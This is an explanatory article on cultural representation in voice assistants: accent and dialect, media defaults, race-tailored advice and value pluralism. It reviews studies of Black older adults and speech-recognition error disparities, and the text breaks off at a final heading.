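# Cultural representation in voice assistants and value pluralism in language models: accent, media, advice and who sets the defaults

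## How an assistant gets its voice, its content and its defaults

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT, is software that takes spoken requests and answers aloud. For years Alexa and Siri mostly handled short commands, such as requests to play a song, set a timer or report the weather. Amazon and Apple have since rebuilt them around large language models, which are programs that generate text from statistical patterns in large collections of writing. ChatGPT has run on such models from the start. People now also use voice assistants for conversation and advice.

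Alexa+, Amazon's rebuilt version of Alexa, became free for Amazon Prime subscribers in February 2026 and is open to all US customers. Amazon (2026) reports that tens of millions of people joined the trial programme, and that the service runs on language models from Amazon and the AI company Anthropic. Apple (2026) announced its rebuilt Siri in June, initially for English, and added more languages on 26 October. Axios' *Apple debuts software updates amid Siri overhaul* (2026) reports a deal under which Google's Gemini models help power the new Siri.

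In February 2026, 35% of American adults had a smart speaker, a loudspeaker with an assistant built in. The figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. Ownership was about the same among Black adults (35%) and White adults (33%), but fell to 24% among people aged 65 and over. Chatbot use fell much further, from 49% of all adults to 23% of that age group. The speaker figure leaves out people who talk to an assistant only on their phone.

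### One request, from microphone to loudspeaker

Suppose someone says to a voice assistant, "Suggest something to listen to while I exercise." In most products, the request passes through a chain of separate programs. *DuplexCascade* (2026), which proposes a faster version of this chain, describes the usual arrangement, in which a speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Here, a recommendation service may also supply the titles. At each stage, somebody made choices before the user spoke.

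Engineers build a speech recogniser from recordings of people talking, paired with transcripts of what they said. They have to choose whose recordings to use, and a recogniser built from few examples of a given pronunciation is more likely to get it wrong. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) points out that errors accumulate from one module to the next. If the recogniser writes "exorcise" for "exercise" in a request for music, the language model receives the wrong word, and neither it nor any later module has access to the original sound.

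Even a perfect transcript leaves out information carried by the voice. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding across more than 100 languages and dialects, treats text as a lossy compression of speech because transcription removes tone, stress and regional nuance, which can be critical for telling meanings apart in heavy dialects. In a chained system, the language model receives little besides the words, so it can't tell how old the speaker is or where they come from unless the words or the user's account reveal it.

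**The language model.** The kitchen request leaves open whether to play music, a podcast or an audiobook, and in what language, decade or tempo. Even "exercise" could mean a ten-kilometre run or twenty minutes of stretching in a chair. The model has to fill these gaps, and several groups of people shape how it does so. Developers choose the training text, which makes some suggestions more likely than others. They then hire raters to compare answers, and adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer (preference training). Many also publish a document on how the model should behave (a model specification). Finally, the business that puts the model into a product writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. The business might use it to keep spoken answers short and to offer titles from its own music service.

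A *default* is what a system does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything else. If the business instructs an assistant to promote its own music service, that behavior is not a default, but the user cannot tell the difference, having requested neither. Defaults and business instructions may also come from different companies. For example, Amazon deploys Alexa+ but gets some of its models from Anthropic, and Apple deploys a Siri that draws on Google's models.

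A model can name any song mentioned in its training text, but the speaker can only play what is in a catalogue. Prime members get Amazon Music with their subscription, and Amazon presents Alexa+ as a way to get more out of it. On the Alexa+ launch page, Amazon also promises help with discovering new artists and suggestions based on the user's interests. These suggestions depend on decisions about which recordings to license, which to label as workout music and how to rank them. Someone with years of listening history may get suggestions that follow it, while a newcomer's first suggestion depends much more on what the company decided for everybody.

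**Speech synthesis.** Developers build an assistant's voice from recordings, usually with a pronunciation dictionary, so somebody has to decide who records and which pronunciations count as correct. Few people may be involved, as with Google's voice for Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. *Alexa, Google Assistant, and Siri's language options*, a study of the three assistants' language menus as of February 2025 and of 41 company and media texts, describes how that voice was made, based on Google's own blog. Google's researchers wanted "one unique speaker, with the standard accent". They drew up a pronunciation dictionary for the project, the people who recorded speech followed it, and Google's Bangladeshi community voted for the ideal voice. Google then released the dictionary under an open licence, so other companies could build the same pronunciations into their products and the project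 team's decisions could become closer to a standard.

An assistant's *persona* is the consistent character it presents through its voice, wording, tone and apparent background. No one needs to have written it as a whole. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, traces it to a sequence of choices about training data, fine-tuning, system prompts, governing documents and what to show on the screen. According to the review, popular chatbots typically adopt one default persona, a friendly and helpful assistant, and hide its selection and tuning from the user. The character is consistent only to a degree. The review cites evidence that a model can drift noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns of conversation.

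### Models that take in sound directly

The chain is no longer the only design. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for businesses to build into their own products. The Next Web (2026) reports that this single model takes in audio, reasons and produces audio without an intermediate transcript, whereas the usual practice is to combine one company's transcription, another's language model and a third's synthetic voice.

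ChatGPT's voice mode changed in July 2026. The new model, GPT-Live, holds the conversation and can pass harder questions to a separate, more capable model while it keeps talking, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (Willison, 2026). The Batch, an AI newsletter, says that separating talking from reasoning may be the more important part of the design, because OpenAI can upgrade the reasoning without rebuilding the voice. The separation also means that the accent and the advice can still come from different models.

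Direct audio makes it possible to solve the problem of the lost accent, but so far not reliably. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) followed information about how people speak (emotion, speaking rate, voice quality) through the stages of several audio language models. All the models encoded it strongly at the first stage, but they differed in how they used it later and often did not use it at all. People also still make the older choices in a new form, by selecting the recordings that go into the model and the voices that come out of it.

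### Accent, dialect and the idea of a neutral voice

An *accent* is a pattern of pronunciation. A *dialect* is a variety of a language with its own grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation. A company can therefore give an assistant a new accent by swapping the synthetic voice, but a new dialect requires different sentences from the language model.

Two dialects matter most for the evidence on American users. *African American English* (AAE) is a dialect that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. Its grammar follows consistent rules, so its differences from textbook English are not mistakes. For example, "he be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working at this moment, so a speech recogniser that "corrects" it to "he is working" changes the meaning. *Standard American English* (SAE) is the variety that US schools, news programmes and most software use. Many people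 speak both dialects, and many use SAE grammar with an accent that listeners associate with Black Americans, so neither race nor accent determines which dialect someone will use with a machine.

*Code-switching* is changing one's dialect, accent or language to suit the listener, in this case a voice assistant. Linguists also use the term for mixing languages within a conversation. Voice assistants accommodate some code-switching, but often only in users' requests. In early 2025, Siri's Indian English option accepted English mixed with any of nine Indian languages, including Tamil, but replied only in English or Hindi.

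Every assistant that speaks has an accent. Most Americans pronounce the *r* at the end of "car" and most people in England do not, so a synthesiser must do one or the other. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) notes that speech unavoidably signals social identity in ways that writing does not, and that American and British accents dominate English speech synthesis. A voice seems "neutral" when the listener does not notice its accent, so which voices seem neutral depends on who is listening. The accent in a recording may go unnoticed in Ohio but sound plainly American in Lagos.

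Companies offer a choice of accents, but they mostly sort it by country. In February 2025, Alexa listed six varieties of English, Siri nine and Google Assistant thirteen. Each list had one entry for the United States and none for AAE. The study of these menus argues that they treat the English of White Americans as American English itself. That is a fair reading of the labels, but Siri's single American option contains several voices, and in a 2023 survey cited in the study, listeners took one of them for a young Black man from the Southeast. The study's theoretical framework also allows for a practical motive, since standardisation aims to reduce miscommunication. Its author grants that technical limits may make some standardisation necessary, though someone still has to choose the standard. On newer devices, the rebuilt Siri lets users adjust the expressiveness and pace of its voice, which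 gives them control over delivery, a separate matter from accent.

### Cultural difference, disagreement and value pluralism

Discussions of whom an assistant serves often conflate three claims. The simplest is the fact that people differ in culture. They grow up with different music, food, jokes and ways of addressing their elders. These differences need not involve any dispute. If one neighbour exercises to gospel and another to techno, an assistant that knew their tastes could please both.

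People also disagree about values. One parent wants the kitchen speaker to skip songs with explicit lyrics unless told otherwise, while the other thinks an adult's request should be enough. A larger catalogue will not help them, because they want incompatible things from the same device and need a way to decide between them.

*Value pluralism* is the philosophical thesis that there are several basic values, which cannot be reduced to one and can conflict. Its best-known defender is the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A pluralist might say that honesty and kindness are both worth having for their own sake, and that when a frank answer would hurt, there is no common unit for comparing them. Monists reply that both matter because of a single value, such as wellbeing, so the apparent conflict is only a difficult calculation about which answer serves that value best.

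Neither of the two facts establishes value pluralism, because a monist can accept that people disagree about everything and conclude that many of them are mistaken. Pluralism also doesn't depend on those facts. In a town where everyone shared one culture and agreed on every moral question, a resident could still face a choice between honesty and kindness. Pluralism also allows some answers to be better than others, since a pluralist can hold that cruelty serves none of the basic values.

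Designers of an assistant have reason to offer more voices and a wider catalogue because cultures differ, and to care about who decides and how because people disagree about values. If value pluralism is also true, even a perfectly informed and fairly chosen default will sometimes give up one real good for another, and more data about users won't prevent that loss.

In interviews, some Black older adults judged a voice assistant by whether its accent, the media it offered and the advice it gave reflected their own community. Their answers raise the question of whether one default can serve people whose communities differ in these ways, and who should choose it. In a chained system, complaints about the accent trace to the synthesiser, those about media largely to the catalogue and those about advice to the language model, and each component may come from a different company. Most of the direct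 evidence on such judgements comes from Black Americans, so claims about other groups need their own support.

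## What Black older adults asked of a voice assistant

Much of the evidence on accent, media and advice comes from *Black Older Adults’ Perception of Using Voice Assistants* (2025). Green, Polite and colleagues asked 26 Black older adults in the United States to comment on plans for a voice assistant that would guide people through recovery at home after a serious illness. The assistant had not yet been built. Patients often go from a great deal of medical attention to almost none once they leave hospital, and paid home care is scarce and expensive. Earlier research they cite found that Black patients are less likely to receive recovery treatment after they leave. Cancer specialists had already written the twelve-week recovery programme, which covered exercise, diet and emotional wellbeing, from national guidelines for cancer survivors. Green and colleagues wanted to know what would make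 Black older adults willing to follow it, and what they thought of a voice assistant as the guide.

### Three videos and twelve storyboards

The team held five focus groups over Zoom, each lasting about an hour, and showed three short videos in which an older Latina exercises with help from Alexa. In the first, Alexa leads her through fifteen minutes of breathing exercises and reads aloud from *Pride and Prejudice* between instructions. It then offers *The Scarlet Letter*, *War and Peace* and *The Great Gatsby*. In the second, each workout she completes adds a flower to a digital garden, and she can send the news to a friend. In the third, she teaches Alexa the exercises from her physical therapist and weeks later asks it to remind her of one. The team had tried to make the videos inclusive but had not tailored them to Black patients.

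Fifteen of the 26 participants also had a one-to-one session of about half an hour, within a week of their group session. They responded to twelve storyboards, simple drawings with captions, in which an assistant named Carol helps an older woman named Nana. Each storyboard covered one part of the programme, and the team kept the more sensitive parts, such as weight and mental health, for these one-to-one sessions. The team left Carol's physical form vague in the drawings so that participants would concentrate on the situations.

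Polite, who is Black, ran every session. She and Green, who is also Black, analysed the transcripts, partly because participants often spoke AAE and both researchers knew it well. Polite asked participants to imagine they were at home after medical treatment and invited them to be "mean" about the ideas.

### Whose voice, and whose accent

Most of Green and colleagues' participants wanted the assistant to represent Black culture in some way, and for several this meant its voice. One participant, P14, objected to having "a white person in my house all day" giving her orders. P15, a woman, asked for Black women's voices. P7 acknowledged that a Black speaker could not talk to every group of users, but she wanted someone "more in tune".

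P14's remark concerns the assistant's role as well as its pronunciation. In these scenarios the assistant gives instructions, notices that Nana has gained weight and calls her doctor, all inside her home. P14 might accept a voice for reading out the weather but not for that role. Green and colleagues did not vary the role and the accent separately, so it is unclear how much of the objection was to a White-sounding voice and how much to taking orders from one. Two other participants cared about delivery. They wanted a calm voice for breathing exercises and a lively one for energetic activities, and a voice with any accent could do both.

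Many participants also disliked the accent of the woman on the screen. She plays the user, not the assistant, although Green and colleagues at one point describe hers as the voice used in the system. P20 complained that she didn't speak English clearly enough. P25 said that people in the South would not understand "Hispanic dialects", and P7, who had asked for someone more in tune, said that the woman's "Latin tongue" threw her off. Members of four of the five groups commented on the accent, so one talkative group can't explain the reaction. But P9 looked uncomfortable during the criticism and urged P7 to set the woman aside and concentrate on Alexa.

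These complaints mix two problems that need different remedies. If listeners can't make out the words, slower speech or captions might be enough. If they understand every word but don't feel that the programme is for them, only a different speaker will help. The second complaint is hard to turn into a general rule, because a Latina patient might find this woman's voice the most familiar in the programme. The wish to hear one's own community is a good reason for a company to offer several voices, but not to make any one community's voice the default for everybody.

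Replacing the woman with a Black performer would not have settled the argument either. P5 proposed Redd Foxx, a well-known Black comedian and actor. He imagined Foxx struggling comically through the exercises and thought this would motivate him, because "if he can do it, I can do it". P6, another man in the same group, agreed that someone more relatable should take over but did not want Foxx, apparently because he found Foxx's personality too extreme. The two men shared a race, a sex and a social circle, so a system that matched performers to users on such traits would probably have given them the same one. P5's idea also depends on who carries it out, since a technology company that built an assistant around a Black man struggling with exercise would run a considerable risk of caricature.

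African American participants in *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), a study of plans for a Black-sounding synthetic voice, also strongly feared a voice built on exaggerated or negative stereotypes. One asked for representation but not "too much representation". Another wondered how a single voice could reflect the community's different dialects and sounds.

### Novels and flowers

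P5 did not want to exercise to *Pride and Prejudice* or *The Great Gatsby*, and suspected that most Black Americans would feel the same way. P1 had noticed that "none of the books were Black books". Green and colleagues take "Black books" to mean books by or about Black people, or books that Black readers have widely accepted. The rest of the group agreed that the assistant should offer a representative selection, not only the "classics".

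The team drew these novels at random from a list of free e-books at Project Gutenberg, an online library, and did not choose them to suit White listeners. Even so, most participants pointed to moments in the scenarios that seemed meant for a White audience, and the reading list was the clearest case. A default can reflect a particular culture without anyone intending it. Here the choice of library mattered, because a random draw could only return books that were on its list.

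P9 objected to the same books because of their difficulty, not because of race. She said they were "not easy reads" and that people with less education might struggle with them. Adding more Black authors would not necessarily solve that problem, since a demanding novel by a Black author would put off the same listeners. All the participants were Black, so the study also can't show whether older White people would enjoy doing breathing exercises to Jane Austen any more than they did. Some of the dislike may come from combining a long nineteenth-century novel with exercise.

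Many of the men and a few of the women were reluctant to use the flower garden, which the team had adapted from earlier research in which garden metaphors helped to change people's behaviour. P3 would have preferred a ball game with home runs, and P21 wanted to make free throws. P4 thought that an engineer would sooner report having done the exercises than send somebody a flower. Among the women, P9 disliked the garden and P20 would rather have had something like a casino. A designer could not tell which of these to offer from knowing that a user is Black, and knowing that the user is a woman would help only a little.

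### Advice that takes race into account

The evidence on advice is the weakest. Green and colleagues list race-specific medical advice among the needs they found, but their main evidence is a remark by P26, who said that Black people's physiology is different and that a cholesterol level considered high for White people is a normal baseline for Black people. They also cite research in which cholesterol carries different risks for the two groups, but that is a narrower claim than P26's and doesn't mean a high reading is harmless for a Black patient. Whether medical advice should vary by race is contested, and a participant's wish for such advice can't settle the question.

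Advice can also reflect a community without making any claim about biology. In one of the team's sketches for a later version, a patient with heart disease asks how to cut the salt or saturated fat in a favourite recipe while keeping the dish true to its region or culture. The medical goal is the same as for any other heart patient, but the way of reaching it changes. Similarly, Green and colleagues recommend keeping the programme's essential recovery activities the same for everyone, because changing them could widen existing gaps in recovery, while letting the material around them vary.

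An assistant can tailor its advice to race only if it is told the user's race or infers it, and several participants were wary of how it might use that information. P12 feared that the assistant would sell or share her data, and that cultural bias might affect how it took in what she told it. P15 asked where the data would go. Green and colleagues connect these worries to the Tuskegee Syphilis Study, in which researchers deliberately withheld penicillin from more than 300 Black men with syphilis. They also cite a 2023 study in which some language models repeated racist ideas about pain, including that Black people feel less of it. A model that repeats such ideas could do more harm if it has identified the patient as Black. Using the patient's race could therefore make the advice better or worse, and the patient would have trouble telling which had happened.

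Participants also raised the question of responsibility, which a familiar voice and well-chosen books would not settle. P1 wanted to know what liability Carol would have if he followed a suggestion and seriously injured himself. P16 imagined getting hurt while alone in the house.

### A redesign with less culture in it

After hearing this, Green and colleagues removed all media and metaphors "with cultural signifiers that could push people away" from the patient's screen. The resulting design is a plain exercise and education programme. A clinician chooses one of three preset versions, for patients who can walk, who use a chair or who cannot leave their bed, and then adjusts it to the patient. The clinician or an AI chatbot can use a chat feature to send messages and explain what an activity is for.

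Their recommendations for later versions point in the other direction. Users should be able to choose among synthetic voices and styles of communication. Books and music could come from services that already know a person's tastes, such as Spotify or Netflix, because people of the same race, age and gender often like different things. To avoid caricature, designers should consult members of the Black community about how to include Black culture, and should hire community experts to adapt generic content. (P5 and P6 might not have hired the same expert, which raises the question of who may speak for a group.)

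Removing the novels and the garden is a sensible first step. The exercises work without them, and a screen without flowers will not annoy P3 or P20. But removal does not give participants what they asked for. P1 wanted Black books, and the new screen has no books. The accent cannot be removed, because every voice has one. The team can let users choose a voice, but somebody still has to decide which voices to offer and which one is the default. Plain medical content has a similar problem. As Green and colleagues point out, the national guidelines behind the programme are very broad, and few researchers have tested how well they work across racial and ethnic groups. Leaving the advice unchanged would keep whatever assumptions the guidelines contain.

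Green and colleagues also suggest that a future assistant could analyse how a user talks and offer voices in a matching accent or dialect, which would spare people from working through a long menu. But this would depend on the kind of constant sensing that made participants uneasy. It could also lead the assistant to offer a voice the user doesn't want, since someone who speaks AAE with friends may not want to hear it from a machine. The team proposes letting users switch off the more intrusive kinds of sensing and keep the rest, which addresses the privacy worry better than the risk of an unwelcome voice.

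### Fair, inclusive and representative

In *Envisioning Equitable Speech Technologies for Black Older Adults*, Brewer, Harrington and Heldreth (2023) describe design workshops and interviews they held with 16 Black older adults about voice technology that would better understand their cultural context. They found tensions between what it means for such technology to be fair, inclusive and representative.

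The 2025 focus groups give examples of how an assistant can meet one of these aims but not another. An assistant might understand every user equally well, which is one kind of fairness, and still answer all of them in a White-sounding voice. Adding a Black voice to the menu would include more people. Whether it also represented them would depend on the voice, since one modelled on Redd Foxx would suit P5 much better than P6.

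Brewer, Harrington and Heldreth also question whether and how researchers can model cultural representation with large language models. Green and colleagues interpret this as doubt about whether a language model can include Black voices authentically. Part of that doubt is about skill, and language models have improved a great deal since 2023. A model with enough AAE in its training text may produce fluent AAE. The other part is about whose speech a model should produce and for whom, which better imitation does not resolve. A model that reproduced AAE perfectly would have made the product worse for one participant in the synthetic-voice study, who did not want the project to go down the path of "Ebonics" (another name for AAE), even though its aim was a voice that sounded African American.

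*Intersectional Ageism* (Brewer, Harrington and Heldreth, 2024) describes workshops with 16 Black older adults, probably the same people, who wanted conversational technology to represent older age authentically as well as race. They might therefore feel that a Black voice that sounds thirty is still not meant for them.

### How far these interviews can be trusted

Small studies like these are good at finding objections that designers had not thought of, such as one man's annoyance at a flower garden, but they can't show how many patients would feel the same way. Of the 26 people in the focus groups, 20 had at least a bachelor's degree and 17 reported household incomes above $75,000 a year. Green and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for people with less education or money. P6 said that people who grew up in "the hood", as he had, would not be able to get access to such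 a programme. For them, the price and the internet connection might matter before the accent does. Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, worked with 30 lower-income Black older adults and a real Google Home, and reported that these users had to code-switch to communicate with it.

The members of each group also knew one another, for example from a sewing group or a college fraternity. This probably made the conversation franker, but it also means the 26 participants' opinions were not fully independent. P1 and P5, who made the quoted complaints about the lack of Black books and the choice of Austen, were in the same group of six. Green and colleagues write that "most" participants saw scenarios as aimed at White people, but they don't give a count.

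On the other hand, participants seem to have brought up race themselves. The questions Green and colleagues quote are open, such as what people would change about the assistant in the video, and the introduction to the sessions mentions age and medical treatment but not race. Answers to such questions deserve more weight than a "yes" to "Would you like a Black voice?" However, the team had recruited people because they were Black, and a Black researcher led the discussion. Both may have made race easier to talk about and more likely to come up.

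Participants agreed most on things other than culture. Everyone wanted the assistant to ask permission before it started anything, and everyone liked the storyboard in which Carol finds Nana in pain and suggests ten minutes of exercises she can do in bed. Many thought of the product as something for frailer people and doubted that they would use it themselves, which a better-chosen voice would do little to change. P10 said that for "able body people at our age, I'm not a fan".

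The study's largest gap is that nobody in the focus groups used a Black-voiced assistant or followed the programme through an actual recovery. They only watched videos and looked at drawings. Participants predicted that Black voices, books and music would motivate them, and they may well enjoy these features, but that may not keep them exercising in the ninth week. To find out, researchers would need to compare at least two versions of the assistant that differ only in voice, and record which one people trust or obey. Green and colleagues call for studies that vary the assistant's race, tone and accent. Other researchers have run experiments with matched voices, and not all of their results agree with what the focus groups said.

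## Accent and dialect: being understood and being spoken to

The Black older adults who asked for a Black voice were talking about how an assistant speaks, which is separate from how well it understands them. An assistant could answer in a voice its user loves and still mishear many of their requests.

### How often recognisers get words wrong

Researchers usually judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate (WER). They compare its transcript with what the person said and count the words it substituted (S), dropped (D) and inserted (I). They then divide the total by the number of words the person spoke (N):

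$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "set a timer for thirty seconds" and the recogniser transcribes it as "set timer for thirteen seconds now". It has dropped "a", replaced "thirty" with "thirteen" and added "now". That is three errors in six spoken words, a word error rate of 50%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. The measure also gives every word the same weight, even though losing "a" does no harm here and the wrong number ruins the timer. Two people with the same error rate can therefore get very different service.

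In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Wenzel and colleagues (2023) report that the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. According to *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), the recognisers had particular trouble with the pronunciation and rhythm of African American English. A Black speaker who uses Standard American English grammar could therefore have the same problem.

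A more recent study, *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024), measured how well recognisers transcribed home healthcare patients talking with their nurses. With one Amazon service, the median word error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, figures that a 2026 review, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, still cites. These figures don't show that recognition has got worse since 2020, because the two studies used different recordings. The rate for White patients was much higher than in the earlier study, which suggests that these conversations were harder to transcribe. Neither study covers Alexa+ or the rebuilt Siri, so the size of the gap in those products is an open question.

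*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) cites research from the Pacific Northwest in which speech recognisers made the fewest errors with White speakers, more with speakers of AAE, more still with speakers of Yakama English, a Native American variety, and the most with speakers of Chicano English. Liang and Wassink attribute such gaps mainly to a shortage of these varieties in training recordings.

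### What people do when an assistant mishears them

The 30 participants in Harrington and colleagues' study lived in lower-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Detroit. They kept a five-day diary of health questions, discussed it in interviews, then tried a Google Home in one-to-one sessions. All but two had trouble waking it. One woman left out the "Hey" in "Hey Google" in 13 of her 14 requests. The device also cut people off mid-question. Sometimes it replied that it couldn't help, and people then reworded the question or gave up and asked something else.

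Many participants believed that they had to speak SAE to get an answer. P11 said that people might speak more clearly than in their ordinary dialect or change their words, and compared this to the code-switching that "we do all the time". P31 was blunter about what the device would accept: "No ebonic." Some changed their speech in advance because they assumed the device would misunderstand them. P36 would have needed to write the questions down first, which removes most of the benefit of asking them aloud.

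Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains many of these breakdowns better than age does, but their evidence can't settle that. Seventeen of the 30 participants had never used a smart speaker, and the study had no comparison group of White beginners, who might also forget to say "Hey" or pause in the wrong place. Part of the trouble was specific to the technology of 2020. P2 got no useful answer when she asked how to find out whether she was diabetic, but did get an answer when she asked what to do if she was. A current language model would probably handle either wording.

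Mengesha and colleagues asked 30 Black users of Google products to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight reported changing the way they spoke to be understood. Errors left 23 frustrated and 15 angry, and having to adapt bothered 20. One young woman objected that she had to change "how I speak and who I am, just to talk to technology".

The figure of 28 out of 30 is weak evidence about Black users in general, because Mengesha and colleagues included only people who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors. Even these participants disagreed about the role of race. Of the 28 who answered the question, 15 agreed that they had to adapt because the technology didn't understand people from their racial group, and nine disagreed.

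Liang and Wassink's own survey is larger and more recent. Between July 2023 and August 2025 they questioned 215 people in four places: mostly Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Black speakers in Miami Beach, and mostly Native American speakers in Tucson. When a device failed to understand them, 83% said they repeated themselves. Half chose "stop using technology", including 20 of the 25 people in Tucson. Since all 215 had said they used voice technology regularly, many who chose this answer presumably meant that they gave up on the task, not on the device.

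About 54% of these participants reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion. The share was highest in Tucson (72%) and lowest in Atlanta (44%), so the complaint is not limited to Black Americans. One person on the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." Another, in Atlanta, wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Three quarters were still willing to give voice samples to improve recognition, which raises the question of who would own the recordings.

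Liang and Wassink did not measure error rates or include a comparison group of White SAE speakers, so it is hard to say how much of this effort is extra. Most people who are misheard repeat themselves, slow down or speak up, whatever their dialect, but a White SAE speaker has no reason to put on a "white voice".

### An experiment with scripted mistakes

Diaries and surveys leave open whether Black users feel worse about errors simply because they encounter more of them or because the same error affects them more. Wenzel and colleagues separated these explanations by scripting the errors. They recruited 54 Black and 54 White adults who regularly used voice technology, with an average age of about 26, and told them they were testing a new assistant over Zoom. A researcher actually played prepared replies, which did not depend on participants' pronunciation, in the synthetic voice of a woman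 speaking White American English.

Each participant got one of the two versions at random. In the high-error version, five of the fourteen replies were wrong. For example, when asked for "Hello" by Lionel Richie, the assistant played Adele's song of the same name, and it set a 13-second timer for a pancake that needed 30 seconds. In the low-error version, one reply was wrong. Participants then filled in standard questionnaires about their mood, self-consciousness and self-esteem, including how they felt about the social groups they belonged to.

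Black participants who encountered many errors were more self-conscious and in a less positive mood than those who encountered few, and they thought less of themselves and of their groups. They also rated the assistant lower, at 4.46 on average compared with 5.30. White participants rated it slightly higher with many errors (5.06) than with few (4.77), but this difference could be due to chance. Errors also lowered White participants' self-esteem, but by less.

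This is the strongest evidence that recognition errors hurt some users more than others, because everyone in the high-error group experienced the same errors. Equal error rates might therefore not be enough, since an assistant that misheard Black and White users equally often could still leave Black users feeling worse.

The experiment doesn't show why. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* reports Wenzel's hypothesis that Black people experience miscommunication and racism more often and that these experiences build up. That is plausible, but the team couldn't test it because they didn't measure people's past experiences. They also measured reactions only once, straight after a short session.

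Wenzel and colleagues chose five wrong replies out of fourteen (35.7%) to match the 35% word error rate from 2020, but a recogniser can miss several words without affecting the answer, and a single missed word can make the answer wrong. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a given number of failures, but it doesn't measure how many failures Black users meet at home.

What an assistant says after an error may also matter. Wenzel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people responded better to an assistant that said it seemed to have made a mistake than to one that said, "Sorry, I didn't get that." That experiment did not look at race, but taking the blame still seems a sensible default because many people in these studies blamed themselves.

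All 108 participants heard the same White-sounding voice. A Black-sounding assistant might have reduced the effect for Black participants, or made it worse, since being misheard by an assistant with a voice like one's own could be more insulting. Wenzel and colleagues suggest testing this next.

### Two reasons to like a voice

People tend to like those who resemble them, a tendency psychologists call *similarity-attraction*, and this seems to extend to machines. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (Ravi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) summarises early studies in which users preferred agents that shared their linguistic background and thought them more expert, even when all the agents performed equally well. Similarity-attraction therefore predicts that a speaker of AAE will prefer an assistant that speaks AAE.

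But people also learn which accents carry prestige. Americans may find a British accent more credible than their own. Ravi and colleagues also cite research in which listeners judged Black-accented agents to be friendlier and funnier but less competent. The same listener may warm to a familiar voice and still prefer to get facts from a prestigious one. An experiment's result may therefore depend on whether the researchers ask about warmth or trust, and on whether the assistant is chatting or giving instructions.

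### Suggestions written in AAE and in Queer slang

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers used an online research platform to recruit 498 speakers of AAE and 487 speakers of Queer slang, a vocabulary associated with LGBTQ+ Americans. Each participant watched two short videos full of easily missed details and answered hard questions about them, such as what colour a woman's watch was. Participants got written suggestions in SAE for one video and in AAE or Queer slang, whichever they spoke, for the other. The order varied between participants.

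The researchers prompted popular language models for friendly opening phrases in SAE, combined these with expressions of moderate confidence from an earlier study, and used GPT-4 to produce versions in AAE and Queer slang. They kept only phrases that at least four out of five checkers recognised as AAE or Queer slang. Participants didn't converse with a live model. They saw how the agent introduced its answer, but not the answer, and chose either to use it or to work the question out alone. *Reliance* was the share of times they chose to use it.

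The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Positive numbers favour the SAE agent.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Less frustration | 0.21 | 0.245 |
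| Sense of a social presence | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Choice between the two agents | 0.44 | 0.009 (not significant) |

AAE speakers favoured the SAE agent on every measure except social presence, where there was no clear difference. The effect on their reliance was very small, but their preference for SAE was much clearer when they had to choose between the agents. Queer slang speakers had no overall favourite, though they found the slang agent more frustrating and felt a stronger social presence from it. The paper's abstract reads as if both groups relied more on SAE, but the difference was not statistically significant for Queer slang speakers (p = 0.09).

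These results cover only the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the dialect or slang. They also measure whether people accepted help, not whether the help was good. The answers were hidden, so nobody could benefit from relying on one agent over the other. If an assistant is often wrong, a dialect that makes its users a little more sceptical might be better for them.

Some AAE speakers liked the AAE agent, and one said its answers "felt more like me talking". Others found it offensive or fake. One thought it sounded "like a joke and not natural", and another disliked the idea of AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. A third said the agent seemed not to know "how to speak proper English", which criticises AAE itself rather than the imitation.

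Basoah and colleagues attribute the preference for SAE primarily to the model's failure to use AAE naturally or respectfully. Their own count of the comments only partly supports this. They tagged about 3% of AAE speakers' comments as calling the AAE agent unnatural and 1.4% as calling it disrespectful, compared with 15.6% as praising the SAE agent for being easy to understand and 11.6% as describing it as formal. People don't always write down their real reasons, and a brief comment can hide a strong reaction. Still, these comments suggest that more people thought SAE suited the job than felt mocked by the AAE agent.

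According to Basoah and colleagues, one possible reason people reacted differently to AAE and Queer slang is that many people learn AAE at home as their first language, whereas most speakers of Queer slang pick it up later. One participant enjoyed being called "diva", which suggests that some people were happy to treat the slang as a game with a machine. A result for one variety is therefore a poor guide to another, and neither result is much evidence about, for example, Chicano English.

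### Adding a voice

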